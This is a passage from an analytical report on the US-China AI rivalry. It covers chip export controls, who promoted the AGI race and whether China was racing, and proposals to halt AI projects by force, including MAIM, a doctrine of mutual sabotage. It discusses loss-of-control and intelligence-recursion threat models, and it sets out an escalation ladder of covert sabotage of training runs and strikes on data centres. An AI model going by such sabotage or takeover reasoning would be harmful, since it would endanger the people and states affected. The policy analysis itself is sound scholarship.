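In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which was chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Its members included executives from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, all of which sold or hoped to sell computing services to the government. The commission's final report, published in March 2021, warned that the United States was not prepared to compete, and that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans." It recommended a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment, and it wanted the United States to stay two generations ahead of China in chips. It also recommended talks with China and Russia about AI and crises, and a public commitment that only humans would authorise the use of nuclear weapons.

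Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, went further on chips in a speech on 16 September 2022. He said the United States had previously tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" because advanced chips were so fundamental to other technologies. He was speaking at a conference held by an organisation Schmidt had founded to continue the commission's work.

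Three weeks later, on 7 October, the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, and barred Americans from helping Chinese factories produce advanced chips. The rules covered any chip that passed two thresholds, one for how fast it calculated and one for how fast it exchanged data with other chips. The second threshold mattered because developers train large models on thousands of chips working together. Nvidia, the main supplier, soon offered China a version of its A100 chip with slower connections. The Commerce Department extended the rules to cover such chips a year later.

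These controls were the first large coercive action that a government justified partly by AI. In making the case for them, Thea Kendler, a senior Commerce Department official, cited the goal in China's industrial plan of leading the world in AI by 2030 and said that China was using its computing power for surveillance and military modernisation.

Like McKenna's eight battleships, Sullivan's policy offered a way to stay ahead without fighting. But McKenna kept Britain's lead by building more ships, while Sullivan wanted to keep America's partly by slowing China down. Slowing China reduces the shift in power that Americans fear, but it may make the Chinese government expect a shift in America's favor.

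Writers who worry that American controls on chip exports to China could lead to war sometimes cite the American oil embargo of 1941. Japan had oil for two years at most, and its leaders chose to attack while their navy could still fight. The Chinese government faced no such deadline in 2022. Its existing forces could operate without the latest AI chips, and its companies could still buy weaker ones, smuggle better ones or design their own. The comparison would be more worrying if Chinese leaders came to believe that AI would decide the balance of power within a few years.

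China responded with economic measures. It complained to the World Trade Organization, restricted purchases from the American chipmaker Micron and began to require licences for exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone whose Chinese-made chip was more advanced than many Americans had thought possible. Phenomenal World (2025) argues that the controls were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. This is hard to test because China had already been subsidising its chip industry for years.

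Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a snowball effect in which harsher American controls lead China to look for leverage, possibly over Taiwan, where factories make most of the world's advanced chips. By the end of 2024, the economic part of that sequence had happened, but the link to Taiwan was still a forecast. China's largest military exercises around the island up to then took place in August 2022, after a visit by the speaker of the US House of Representatives and before the controls.

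### Military AI and AGI as motives

A government might restrict chip exports because a rival's army could use the chips for targeting and planning, or because it expects the rival to build AGI. In the first case, the controls are a stricter form of ordinary arms-export policy, and delaying the rival by a few years has modest value. If officials expect AGI to give its builder a decisive strategic advantage, the same delay could justify almost any sacrifice.

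The Wire China's *The world's AI ambitions are currently tethered to the U.S.-built cloud* reports that the stated goal in October 2022 was to stop American chips from aiding China's military modernisation. There was evidence for this concern. In a June 2022 study of the Chinese military's public purchase records, researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, identified 97 kinds of AI chip, nearly all designed by American companies.

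Yet some of the people behind the controls had thought about AGI for years. Transformer, citing *WIRED*, attributes the key work to a few officials with ties to CSET, including Jason Matheny, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan. Matheny had studied threats to human survival at Oxford and served on Schmidt's commission. In a 2025 interview, after leaving office, Buchanan said that AGI would bring profound military and economic capabilities and that it was essential for the United States to lead. AGI had by then become a much more common topic in Washington, so the interview is weak evidence of what officials thought in 2022.

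ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, almost eight weeks after the controls. According to Transformer, senior officials then became more interested in AGI and in the ideas that it was close, would arrive suddenly and would give a decisive strategic advantage. Expectations of AGI can therefore help explain why the administration kept tightening its policy, but they probably had less influence on the original decision. A plan to limit computing power country by country was still pending in December 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), which interviewed dozens of people about such proposals, found that only a small group had thought deeply about AI exports. A few officials with strong views on AGI could therefore have had considerable influence, even though the official reason for the controls remained military.

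### The case for a Manhattan Project

The fullest public case for racing to AGI came from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He reasoned that developers were using about three times more computing power each year to train their best models, and that better algorithms were making each unit about three times more useful. Together, these trends meant a tenfold gain every year, or 10,000-fold over four years, which he thought made AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". Companies could then run millions of copies of an AI researcher and compress a decade of progress into a year or less. He argued that the resulting superintelligence would let its owner defeat any rival, perhaps even one with nuclear weapons. He compared this advantage to the one in the 1991 Gulf War, when forces with better technology crushed a large Iraqi army.

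Aschenbrenner wrote that "the free world's very survival" was at stake. He expected China to compete because it could make fairly advanced chips, build power stations faster than the United States and steal secrets from badly protected American laboratories. This was evidence of China's capacity, but for its intentions he relied on a forecast that the Chinese Communist Party would "wake up" to AGI and then make an extraordinary effort, which implied that it had not yet done so. The Admiralty had reasoned from capacity in the same way in 1909. But Aschenbrenner did not hide the assumption, so it is harder to accuse him of exaggerating the threat than to accuse people who later spoke of a Chinese race to AGI as a fact.

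He also feared losing control of AI, and used this as another argument for racing. With a healthy lead, he wrote, the United States could slow down at the critical moment to work on safety, then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* objects that the plan assumed China would not attack first. The United States would then have needed to intimidate China into accepting its terms, or disarm it with acceptable losses. An American monopoly could also help a dictator at home. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, asks what an American victory would achieve if China reached AGI a year or two later and the United States merely stood by. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the assumptions behind such a race also make it self-defeating.

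On 19 November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, officially made a similar proposal. Its first recommendation was that Congress fund "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It defined AGI in a single sentence both as AI at least as good as humans in every cognitive domain and as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task.

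Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI". He also advised the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software to the American military. The commission's report of nearly 800 pages mentioned AGI only a handful of times, all in passages recommending the programme, and gave no evidence that China was racing to build it. The Gaither report had at least estimated how many missiles the Soviet Union would have. A secret Chinese programme might still have existed, and the commission may have had reasons that it did not publish, but judged on what it did publish, Helberg's claim was threat inflation.

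### Who promoted the race

In April 2026 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had co-written the 2018 warning, and three colleagues published *When the Chips Are Down*, a study of how technology companies had promoted the idea of a race with China. One of the co-authors presented much of the same research in an article for Transformer, a publication about AI policy. The article's history draws on congressional testimony, newspaper advertisements, industry white papers, essays, press reports and comments from China specialists.

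Companies used the argument to serve their own interests. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, testified to the Senate after a scandal over the company's handling of personal data. He warned that if the United States restricted innovations such as facial recognition, it would fall behind Chinese competitors. In his notes, which a photographer captured, the prepared answer to any question about breaking up Facebook was that a break-up would strengthen Chinese companies. Because the notes were private, they are better evidence than a speech that he was preparing to use China as a defence against regulation. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, finds the same argument in disputes over competition law, privacy and government support for AI, and says it grew from an occasional talking point into an institutionalised position.

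Military suppliers used the argument to ask for more spending. Alexandr Wang, the head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. His company had a $249 million Pentagon contract. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. In 2024, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI laboratory Anthropic, proposed that a group of democracies build powerful AI quickly while denying rivals the chips to do the same. Aschenbrenner started an investment fund that bought shares in energy, chip and data-centre companies.

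This evidence shows that companies promoted the race and that many of them stood to gain, but it is much weaker on whether they changed policy. Scale AI won its contract in 2022, before Wang testified, so his testimony cannot be the reason it won. The American government had already turned against China over trade, espionage and the telecommunications company Huawei, and might have restricted chips without the AI industry's encouragement. Samm Sacks, a China specialist quoted in the article, describes an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." In securitisation terms, companies were addressing an audience that was ready to accept the claim. A stronger test would compare officials' private reasons before and after companies lobbied them, which would require access to government records.

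The technology industry was also divided. Nvidia had the most to lose from the chip controls and opposed them, warning in 2023 that they would push China to build its own chips. Companies' positions followed their revenues, which fits the suspicion about their motives, but the division also means that the industry as a whole did not simply get the policy it wanted.

The research has its own possible conflict of interest, which Transformer discloses. Its main funder, a foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, also funded CSET and the RAND Corporation, two of the organisations the article describes as shaping Biden's policy. Shakeel Hashim, who co-wrote the study, edits Transformer. The funding is not an obvious reason to doubt the findings, because the article criticises work that the same funder supported.

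### Whether China was racing

Ó hÉigeartaigh's *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2026) calls it a fiction that China is racing the United States to superintelligence in order to achieve lasting dominance. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes his conclusion that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors." He does not deny that the two countries compete in AI.

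He and Kristy Loke, a researcher on Chinese AI policy, wrote in The Wire China that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent and that its leaders had not made AGI a national priority. The leaders mainly wanted to spread AI through the economy to move beyond low-cost exports, and there was no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. Spending figures support this view. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to invest about $53 billion over three years, while Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion in 2025, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*.

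Official statements are poor evidence about secret plans, since the original Manhattan Project was secret too. The spending figures are stronger evidence, because a race to AGI on the terms that Aschenbrenner described would require enormous data centres and great numbers of chips, and outsiders could expect to notice some of them. The absence of construction workers had cast similar doubt on the missile gap. But the chip controls also limited what Chinese companies could buy, so low spending may partly reflect a lack of means rather than a lack of ambition. Brookings notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba both talk about trying to achieve AGI.

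Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that AI has no finish line because advances spread too fast for anyone to stay ahead. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that worked through problems at length before answering. OpenAI said little about its methods, but the release showed rivals that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Arbel and Tokson admit that some leads last, as in stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, where success depends on factories and practical know-how. They also accept that AI capable of improving itself might give a durable lead, though they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to prevent it. If they are right, winning matters less than the advocates of racing believe. Governments could still race for a lead that would not last, and Arbel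 and Tokson think that calling AI a race creates a security dilemma that encourages them to do so.

Many advocates of racing are probably sincere, and Transformer grants that some are true believers with legitimate concerns. A financial interest does not make a warning false. Aschenbrenner's fund suggests that he believed his own forecast about AI, but it is not evidence of whether China was racing, because shares in chipmakers and power companies could rise either way.

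China's military interest in AI is also well documented. A second CSET study, *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), examined 343 Chinese military contracts for AI equipment from 2020 and estimated that the armed forces spent at least $1.6 billion a year on AI systems. That was roughly as much as the United States was spending. Hatz finds that scholars mostly reject the term "arms race" for AI competition as a whole but accept that there could be one in military AI. *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, calls the contest between China and the United States the defining technological rivalry of a generation. China's military interest in AI gave American officials a reason, independent of AGI, to restrict chips, though none of this evidence shows that the Chinese government was trying to build superintelligence.

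The two governments' main agreement on AI in this period also concerned military AI. On 16 November 2024, three days before the commission called for a race to AGI, Biden and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, met in Lima and affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

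## Proposals to stop AI projects by force, 2014 to 2026

People who called for an American race to AGI did not say what China would do if it saw itself losing. By then, people who studied advanced AI had been discussing the possibility of an attack on the leading project for about ten years, and a few of them wanted governments to be ready to carry one out. The first to argue for this publicly feared AI itself more than any foreign government.

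### Strikes to enforce a ban

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom considered what a government might do if it learned that somebody was about to build an AI far more capable than people. He expected it to take over any such project on its own soil. A powerful state might also try to acquire a foreign project through theft, bribery, threats or conquest, and if that failed, it might destroy the project, especially if the host country had no effective deterrent. Bostrom did not recommend such attacks. He recalled that Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann had favoured threatening or launching a nuclear strike to preserve the American monopoly on the bomb, and he thought it might be a sign of progress that the idea now seemed silly or obscene. His remark about deterrents fits the record of attacks on nuclear programmes, because no state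 has attacked the programme of a nuclear-armed rival in peacetime.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), recommended force in an article published by *Time* on 29 March 2023. He was responding to an open letter that had asked laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. Yudkowsky expected that if anyone built a superhuman AI with existing methods, everyone on Earth would die. He called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of AI chips, he wanted the members to be "less scared of a shooting conflict between nations than of the moratorium being violated" and to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike." He added that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of a nuclear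 exchange to prevent large training runs.

Many readers took this as a call for nuclear strikes. Yudkowsky replied that he meant states enforcing an international agreement, with conventional weapons if necessary, and that he still supported the taboo on using nuclear weapons first. The strike he described would still be a preventive attack. The country in his example was not about to attack anyone, and the agreement did not bind it because it had not joined.

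Yudkowsky's proposal applied to the United States as much as to China. He considered an American laboratory as dangerous as a Chinese one, and wrote that anyone who talked of an arms race was a fool. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis, a researcher at MIRI, identifies the plan's main assumptions, which are that outsiders can recognise a dangerous level of progress and intervene at that point, and that the intervention will prevent smarter-than-human AI.

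Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, developed the proposal in their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They wanted the major powers to put advanced AI chips under international monitoring. If a country insisted on building an unmonitored data centre, they argued, the others should ask it to stop, then warn it, and finally destroy the site by sabotage, cyberattack or conventional air strike, even if that country threatened nuclear retaliation.

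Two months later Abecassis and several colleagues at MIRI published a draft agreement. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetical operations, roughly a twentieth of what outside researchers think OpenAI used to train GPT-4, released in 2023. Owners of any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to register it and accept monitoring. Members could act against a country trying to build superintelligence, using military force as a last resort. The limit on training would give inspectors something they could measure, like the cap on Iran's uranium enrichment, but it is so low that it would also end the training of new leading models. The drafters acknowledged that governments were not yet willing to sign such an agreement.

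In the bargaining model, a peace that ends in everyone's death is worth almost nothing, so someone who shares Yudkowsky's certainty about extinction has little reason to refrain from force. Someone who thinks extinction is only possible has to weigh that risk against the danger of bombing a country that may have nuclear weapons, and that comparison depends on a probability that nobody knows how to measure.

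### The case for mutual sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) combined the fear of losing control of AI with the fear of a rival. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco. Eric Schmidt had chaired the commission that wanted to keep the United States two generations ahead of China in chips, and Alexandr Wang, the head of Scale AI, had told Congress that China was outspending the United States. Even so, the three men opposed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. They thought China would detect such a project by satellite and act before it succeeded. They also rejected a voluntary moratorium, because armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid and nobody could verify that they had given them up.

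In March 2025, *Superintelligence Strategy* described Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which each state expects its rivals to sabotage any attempt at AI dominance. The paper argues that a rival's project threatens a state's survival whether it fails or succeeds. If the rival loses control of its AI, everyone is in danger. If it keeps control, it may gain the means to defeat nuclear deterrence, such as sensors that find submarines or defences that stop the missiles left after a first strike. According to the paper, the likeliest route to either outcome is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to design their successors. Its example is 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at about 100 times human speed. Even if this made progress only ten times faster overall, a decade of development would fit into a year.

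Hendrycks and colleagues then argue that rivals could detect such a project in time. Training a leading model takes enormous data centres, and a government could spy on most AI companies with only an undiscovered flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, an office messaging program. Rivals could also disable the project. No current defence can protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building one underground could take three to five times as long and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and saboteurs could strike during construction.

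A government can credibly threaten to disable such a project if it has the means and a strong reason to do so. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that states that understand this will not seek dominance. Their last premise is that states can keep any attacks limited by escalating in steps that both sides know in advance.

| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages, hacking their phones, watching their facilities |
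| Covert sabotage | Stealing a model, secretly degrading a training run, making chips fail more often |
| Overt sabotage | Cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, deleting code |
| Physical attack | Strikes on data centres or the power plants that serve them |
| Wider hostilities | Attacks on many data centres, threats to targets unrelated to AI |

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that physical attacks are probably unnecessary, and that governments should build up their means of cyberattack so that they don't need missiles. It also recommends putting large data centres far from cities and keeping AI chips away from terrorists and rogue states. It proposes that governments agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences so that each could still retaliate. Inspections would help a rival tell a dangerous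 project from an ordinary commercial service, and AI systems might one day carry them out without revealing company secrets. Under the proposal, the standoff would end with the powers jointly supervising a slow process in which AI systems develop better AI, after agreeing to share the benefits.

Hendrycks and colleagues say that MAIM already describes the position of the AI powers and that governments should work to preserve it. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, complain that Hendrycks and colleagues blur these two claims, and a reader who defended the proposal in the comments conceded that it could have been clearer. Delaney separates the claims in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. If states would already attack a project that threatened to dominate them, the advice is a way to make an existing danger more manageable. Otherwise, governments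 that followed it would create the danger by preparing attacks and convincing their rivals that they mean to use them.

### How much a rival's success would threaten

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that a country with superintelligence would dominate the world. When they wrote, China was about six months behind the United States in AI, and progress was fairly steady. If the United States pulled further ahead, China could probably steal the model, and nuclear powers could protect their arsenals against AI-enabled attacks. Delaney adds that a state can physically isolate its nuclear command systems from outside networks. Even an ingenious attempt to jam missile launchers with tiny drones would be unlikely to stop every launcher, and might leave dozens of warheads ready for retaliation.

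Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that a recursion, in which AI speeds up AI research, could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. They cite the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, who have said they expect such a speedup, and argue that no state can base its security on the hope that these companies are wrong. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, and sooner in some fields than in others. Even a brilliant discovery takes time to test and manufacture, so he sees no single moment when one country could impose its will on all the rest.

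Nobody can settle this dispute before a recursion has happened, but it shows that MAIM depends on progress falling within a fairly narrow range of speeds. Rivals have no reason to attack if progress is slow enough for them to keep up, and no time to attack if it is very fast.

Mazarr, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller of the RAND Corporation also objected that threatening sabotage is "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the bid for dominance is the coercive act and that a threat to stop it is self-defence. They say that states could regard an attempt to dominate through superintelligence as an act of war. General Orvil Anderson reasoned the same way about the Soviet Union in the 1940s. This definition lets a government call almost any preventive attack defensive if it believes the worst about what its rival is building. The argument is stronger for AI in one respect,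 because a rival that meant no harm would still endanger its neighbours if it lost control of its system.

### Seeing the danger in time

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in Hendrycks's magazine AI Frontiers, that governments would often misjudge each other's progress. Spies can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may matter more and leaves little physical evidence. In January 2025 DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that had needed much less computing power than its American rivals. Spies would also have many places to watch, since at least a dozen American laboratories were working on leading models, some at several sites.

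Arnold describes two mistakes American analysts might make. They might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud-computing service, conclude that it was close to superintelligence and recommend sabotage, to which China might retaliate. Or they might miss an important new design and do nothing until China had won. Because the second mistake seems fatal, a frightened government will prefer to risk the first. Each side knows the other reasons this way, which gives both a motive to strike early. More spying may not help, because a country cannot easily tell whether a foreign agent is monitoring its progress or stealing its methods in order to win.

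Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence and say that MAIM would reduce the problem through inspections and agreed signals. They are partly right, since the frightened analysts Arnold describes would exist without any doctrine. But a doctrine that makes sabotage the expected response to a dangerous project makes it easier for officials to act on a mistaken report. American intelligence was wrong about Iraq's weapons even after years of inspections by people who knew what they were looking for.

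Even a government with excellent spies would have to decide what would justify an attack. Hendrycks has suggested a red line of thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. Abecassis objects that this is about the latest point at which anyone could respond. Laboratories will also approach it gradually, as each new model takes over a little more of the work, so a rival may never find one step that justifies an attack. Drawing the line earlier does not help much, because a model that is better at ordinary programming is probably also better at AI research. Developers cannot predict exactly what a new model will be able to do, and they often improve it after training.

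Abecassis also considers the argument for inspections circular. Hendrycks and colleagues say that the threat of attack would give states leverage to demand inspections. But a state has to know that its rival has crossed the line before it can threaten to punish the crossing, and without inspections it may not know. Abecassis would rather restrict things that outsiders can count, such as chip factories and large concentrations of computing power, as MIRI's draft agreement would.

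In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most forecasts a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which is long enough for rivals to react. They also deny that deterrence needs precise lines. American generals have said that they might answer a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, without saying how devastating it would have to be, and no rival has shut down the American power grid. This example gives their argument only limited support, because everyone would notice a national blackout and only the American response would be uncertain. With AI research, a rival may also be unsure whether a line has been crossed, and the country doing the research may sincerely believe that it has not crossed one.

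### Whether sabotage would stop a project

Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, and Abecassis points out that they could return to an earlier saved version if sabotage damaged the model. He notes that even Stuxnet damaged only a small part of its target. In the exercises he took part in, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed the work but never stopped it. Missiles would do more damage, but Mazarr and his RAND colleagues argue that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons.

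The RAND critics also question whether the threat would deter anyone. A country would lose its project whether it halted voluntarily or was attacked, so it may as well try. This argument holds if the prize is large enough. Suppose success is worth V, sabotage stops a project with probability s, and a government loses C by racing, including whatever the saboteurs destroy. Racing is then worth (1 − s)V − C, while halting is worth 0 if the rival also halts. The government therefore gains by racing if V is greater than C/(1 − s). Even if sabotage worked 90% of the time, it would gain if success were worth more than ten times C, and Hendrycks and colleagues describe the prize as control of the world.

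If sabotage usually fails, a government can strengthen the threat only by raising C, which means threatening to destroy other things its rival values. Abecassis expects MAIM to shift from attacks that make a project fail to attacks that punish the country behind it, which he considers much more likely to lead to a wider war. He accepts that real governments are more cautious than the calculation assumes. Leaders may decline a gamble that will probably cost them a vast investment, however large the prize.

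Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a rival that refused to stop. The rival would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and it might avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack. If it fortified its data centres and refused to negotiate, it would confirm its "belligerent intentions", and others could consider stronger measures.

The last of these claims is the most dangerous part of the reply. A country that fears sabotage has good reason to protect its data centres, whether or not it wants to dominate anyone. Mazarr wants the United States to hide, disperse and harden its AI facilities to discourage attacks, and Frelinger and Mueller also recommend making them more resilient. Under MAIM, China is supposed to interpret the same precautions as preparation for conquest. This is the security dilemma, and it resembles the Soviet reaction to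 Reagan's missile shield.

### Credibility and the nuclear comparison

Wildeford and Delaney think other countries could deter an attack on an AI project. In 2018 the first Trump administration said it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A Chinese government considering sabotage would have to weigh the possibility of American domination against that of nuclear war, and it might well choose to risk domination. Training an AI is also a normal commercial activity, whereas firing missiles at another country's data centres is far outside accepted behaviour. The United States could add to China's doubts by promising massive retaliation. Delaney notes that China has often issued "final warnings" that came to little, so American leaders might think it was bluffing even if it was not.

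Hendrycks and Khoja answer that norms change when strategic conditions do, and that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Intelligence agencies already spy on foreign AI companies and need little encouragement to prepare cyberattacks. This argument is convincing for milder measures such as espionage and cyberattacks, which governments already use in other disputes. It is much less convincing as a case that one nuclear-armed state would bomb another's data centres.

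The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, a comparison that Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr criticized in a 2025 RAND essay, *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*. Nuclear deterrence kept the peace because each superpower could retaliate after an attack, so neither gained by striking first. Under MAIM, a state strikes before its rival has attacked anyone. Mazarr says this inverts the logic of the Cold War. Wildeford and Delaney, building on the essay, add that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, the attacker is usually obvious, and retaliation is almost certain to work. An attack on an AI project might lack all of these features.

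Hendrycks and Khoja concede much of this. They say that the nuclear parallel was a teaching device and that MAIM is really a form of pre-emption, and they cite the American campaign against Iran's nuclear programme as an example. In this report's terms, MAIM is preventive. Anyone who expects their project to be sabotaged already has a reason to stop it, so this kind of deterrence does not depend on retaliation or on the victim knowing who the attacker was.

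The Iranian example only weakly supports their case. Iran had no nuclear weapons, and after the strikes of 2025 it shut out inspectors and was at war again within eight months. The claim about attribution also conflicts with another part of the argument. Hendrycks and Khoja say that early attacks can serve as a warning to a rival that it has crossed a line. Yet Hendrycks and colleagues value covert sabotage partly because the victim may mistake it for one of the ordinary faults that affect large training runs. A victim that makes this mistake receives no warning, and one that suspects an attack but blames the wrong country will misjudge whose line it has crossed.

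### Keeping an attack limited

The RAND critics' most serious charge is that MAIM would make war more likely. They predict that each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", and call the result a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr argues that a country that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked it could prevent the attack, so the threat gives the leading country a reason to hurry and its rival a reason to strike sooner.

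Hendrycks and Khoja think escalation is unavoidable if rational states race to superintelligence without cooperating. A country such as Russia, which has little AI industry of its own, might even prefer open war if it lost hope of sabotaging or stealing the leader's models. They expect MAIM to start with spying and threats and develop into verified agreements, because governments will not accept intrusive inspections until they have a strong reason to. Yudkowsky also wants agreements backed by force, but he wants governments to sign them first and use force only to uphold them. Under MAIM, governments would have to survive a period of mutual threats before they agreed on what those threats were for.

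Some measures meant to limit an attack could also make one more tempting. A strike on a remote data centre would kill fewer people, which makes retaliation less likely but the strike easier to order. Cyber weapons work best when the target does not know about them, but the ladder works only if both sides know what each is prepared to do. Delaney's list of possible Chinese actions goes well beyond bombing data centres, to repeated assassinations of AI researchers and nuclear explosions high above the United States to destroy electronics. He considers each step much less likely than the one before it.

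Delaney also lists steps that someone who preferred MAIM to an American race might recommend, including writing contingency plans for war, leaving American laboratories somewhat easier to spy on and making China more worried about the race. He thinks the choice depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to make superintelligence safe without extra time, and how good a future shared with China would be compared with one that America dominated. A supporter of MAIM could have a sincere reason to spread fear of AI to a nuclear-armed rival, since the scheme fails if the rival is not afraid enough to act.

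Mazarr would try to reduce the fear instead. He proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that the United States back the promise with good intelligence, continued investment and stronger protection for its own systems. He admits that the two governments trust each other too little for promises to be enough. His plan also depends on his forecast of gradual progress. The commitment problem would return if one country made a sudden leap, because that country would no longer need to keep its promise.

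### The CNAS report and its headlines

In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI*, published on 27 August 2026, Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama White House, set out the options for an American attack. He assumed for the sake of argument that AGI was imminent or already existed, and asked how it would affect the rivalry between the United States and China. He doubted that the first country to build AGI would automatically dominate, because that country would still have to turn the technology into wealth and power at a reasonable cost. He found that AGI was rising on the Chinese government's list of priorities but was not the guiding aim it was in Silicon Valley.

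One of his nine recommendations was that officials use a scenario exercise to work out "when and how the United States might intervene" against a Chinese AGI project. Another was to open diplomatic channels with China and put AGI on the agenda. He also wanted the United States to prepare to reverse-engineer or steal the technology if China got it first.

According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, Stokes thought that sabotage by cyberattack "might not provoke large-scale retaliation", and he called bombs and missiles the final and most dangerous option. The Bulgarian article *Съветник на Обама*, from Dir.bg, reports that he warned that bombing would cross a threshold the United States and China had never crossed. At an online event a week after publication, he said that the Pentagon and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence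 they would need to justify such measures.

Stokes wanted the US government to consider strikes on Chinese data centres and to know what they would involve, but he did not urge it to carry them out. TechRadar and Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures* both took the story from the *South China Morning Post*. Azernews kept fairly close to what Stokes had said, that the United States should prepare for such scenarios. TechRadar's headline had him saying "Bomb Chinese data centers", and the headline of *Irrer Vorschlag* (2026), on the German technology site WinFuture, called it a crazy proposal for the United States to bomb China's AGI data centres. Both headlines dropped his qualifications, as happened with claims about the missile gap and Iraq.

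Chinese outlets reported the proposal at least as harshly. 观察者网's *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), published on the news site Guancha on 4 September, called an American think tank's proposal to attack Chinese data centres reckless in the extreme. William Hartung, an American arms analyst, had used similar words about such strikes. Global Times' *Military strikes on China’s data centers?*, an editorial in a state-run newspaper, called talk of striking civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". It stressed that Kurt Campbell, a founder of CNAS, had later run Asia policy in the White House, and warned that extreme ideas could pass from the think tank into government.

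That is possible, but Stokes held no office, and a think-tank report is weak evidence of what a government intends. The exercise might make an attack less likely, much as the Harmon Report gave American planners reasons to doubt what an atomic attack would achieve. Participants in an exercise on AI would have to work out which Chinese data centres mattered, whether bombing them would stop the project and what China would do next. MAIM's critics think the case for force is weakest on those questions.

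Recommending the exercise in public still had a drawback, since Chinese readers learned within days that a former White House official wanted the Pentagon to prepare the case for bombing their country. TechRadar asked whether the same reasoning would justify a Chinese attack on American data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues had based MAIM on the assumption that it would. American developers were still several months ahead in 2026, so China had more reason than the United States to plan such attacks.

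## What Washington and Beijing have said and done since January 2025

Stokes was out of office when he asked officials to plan for attacks on Chinese data centres. Since January 2025, American officials have often called AI a race their country must win. But the only coercive action either government is known to have taken against the other's AI industry has been economic. The Trump administration also loosened its most important controls when its language was strongest.

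### DeepSeek and the language of winning

On 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to the presidency, DeepSeek released R1, a rival to OpenAI's o1. A week later, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day because investors wondered whether developers would still need so many chips. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry but said cheaper methods would also be good for American companies. Sputnik had shown that Soviet rockets could reach the United States, whereas R1 was a program that anyone could download, and DeepSeek published a paper explaining how it was trained.

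Much of the alarm came from DeepSeek's claim that it had spent about $5.6 million training V3, the model on which it built R1. DeepSeek's paper said that this figure covered only the final training run and left out earlier research and experiments, but many commentators took it as the price of catching up with the United States. Those who omitted the qualification exaggerated the threat, although the model was as good as they said.

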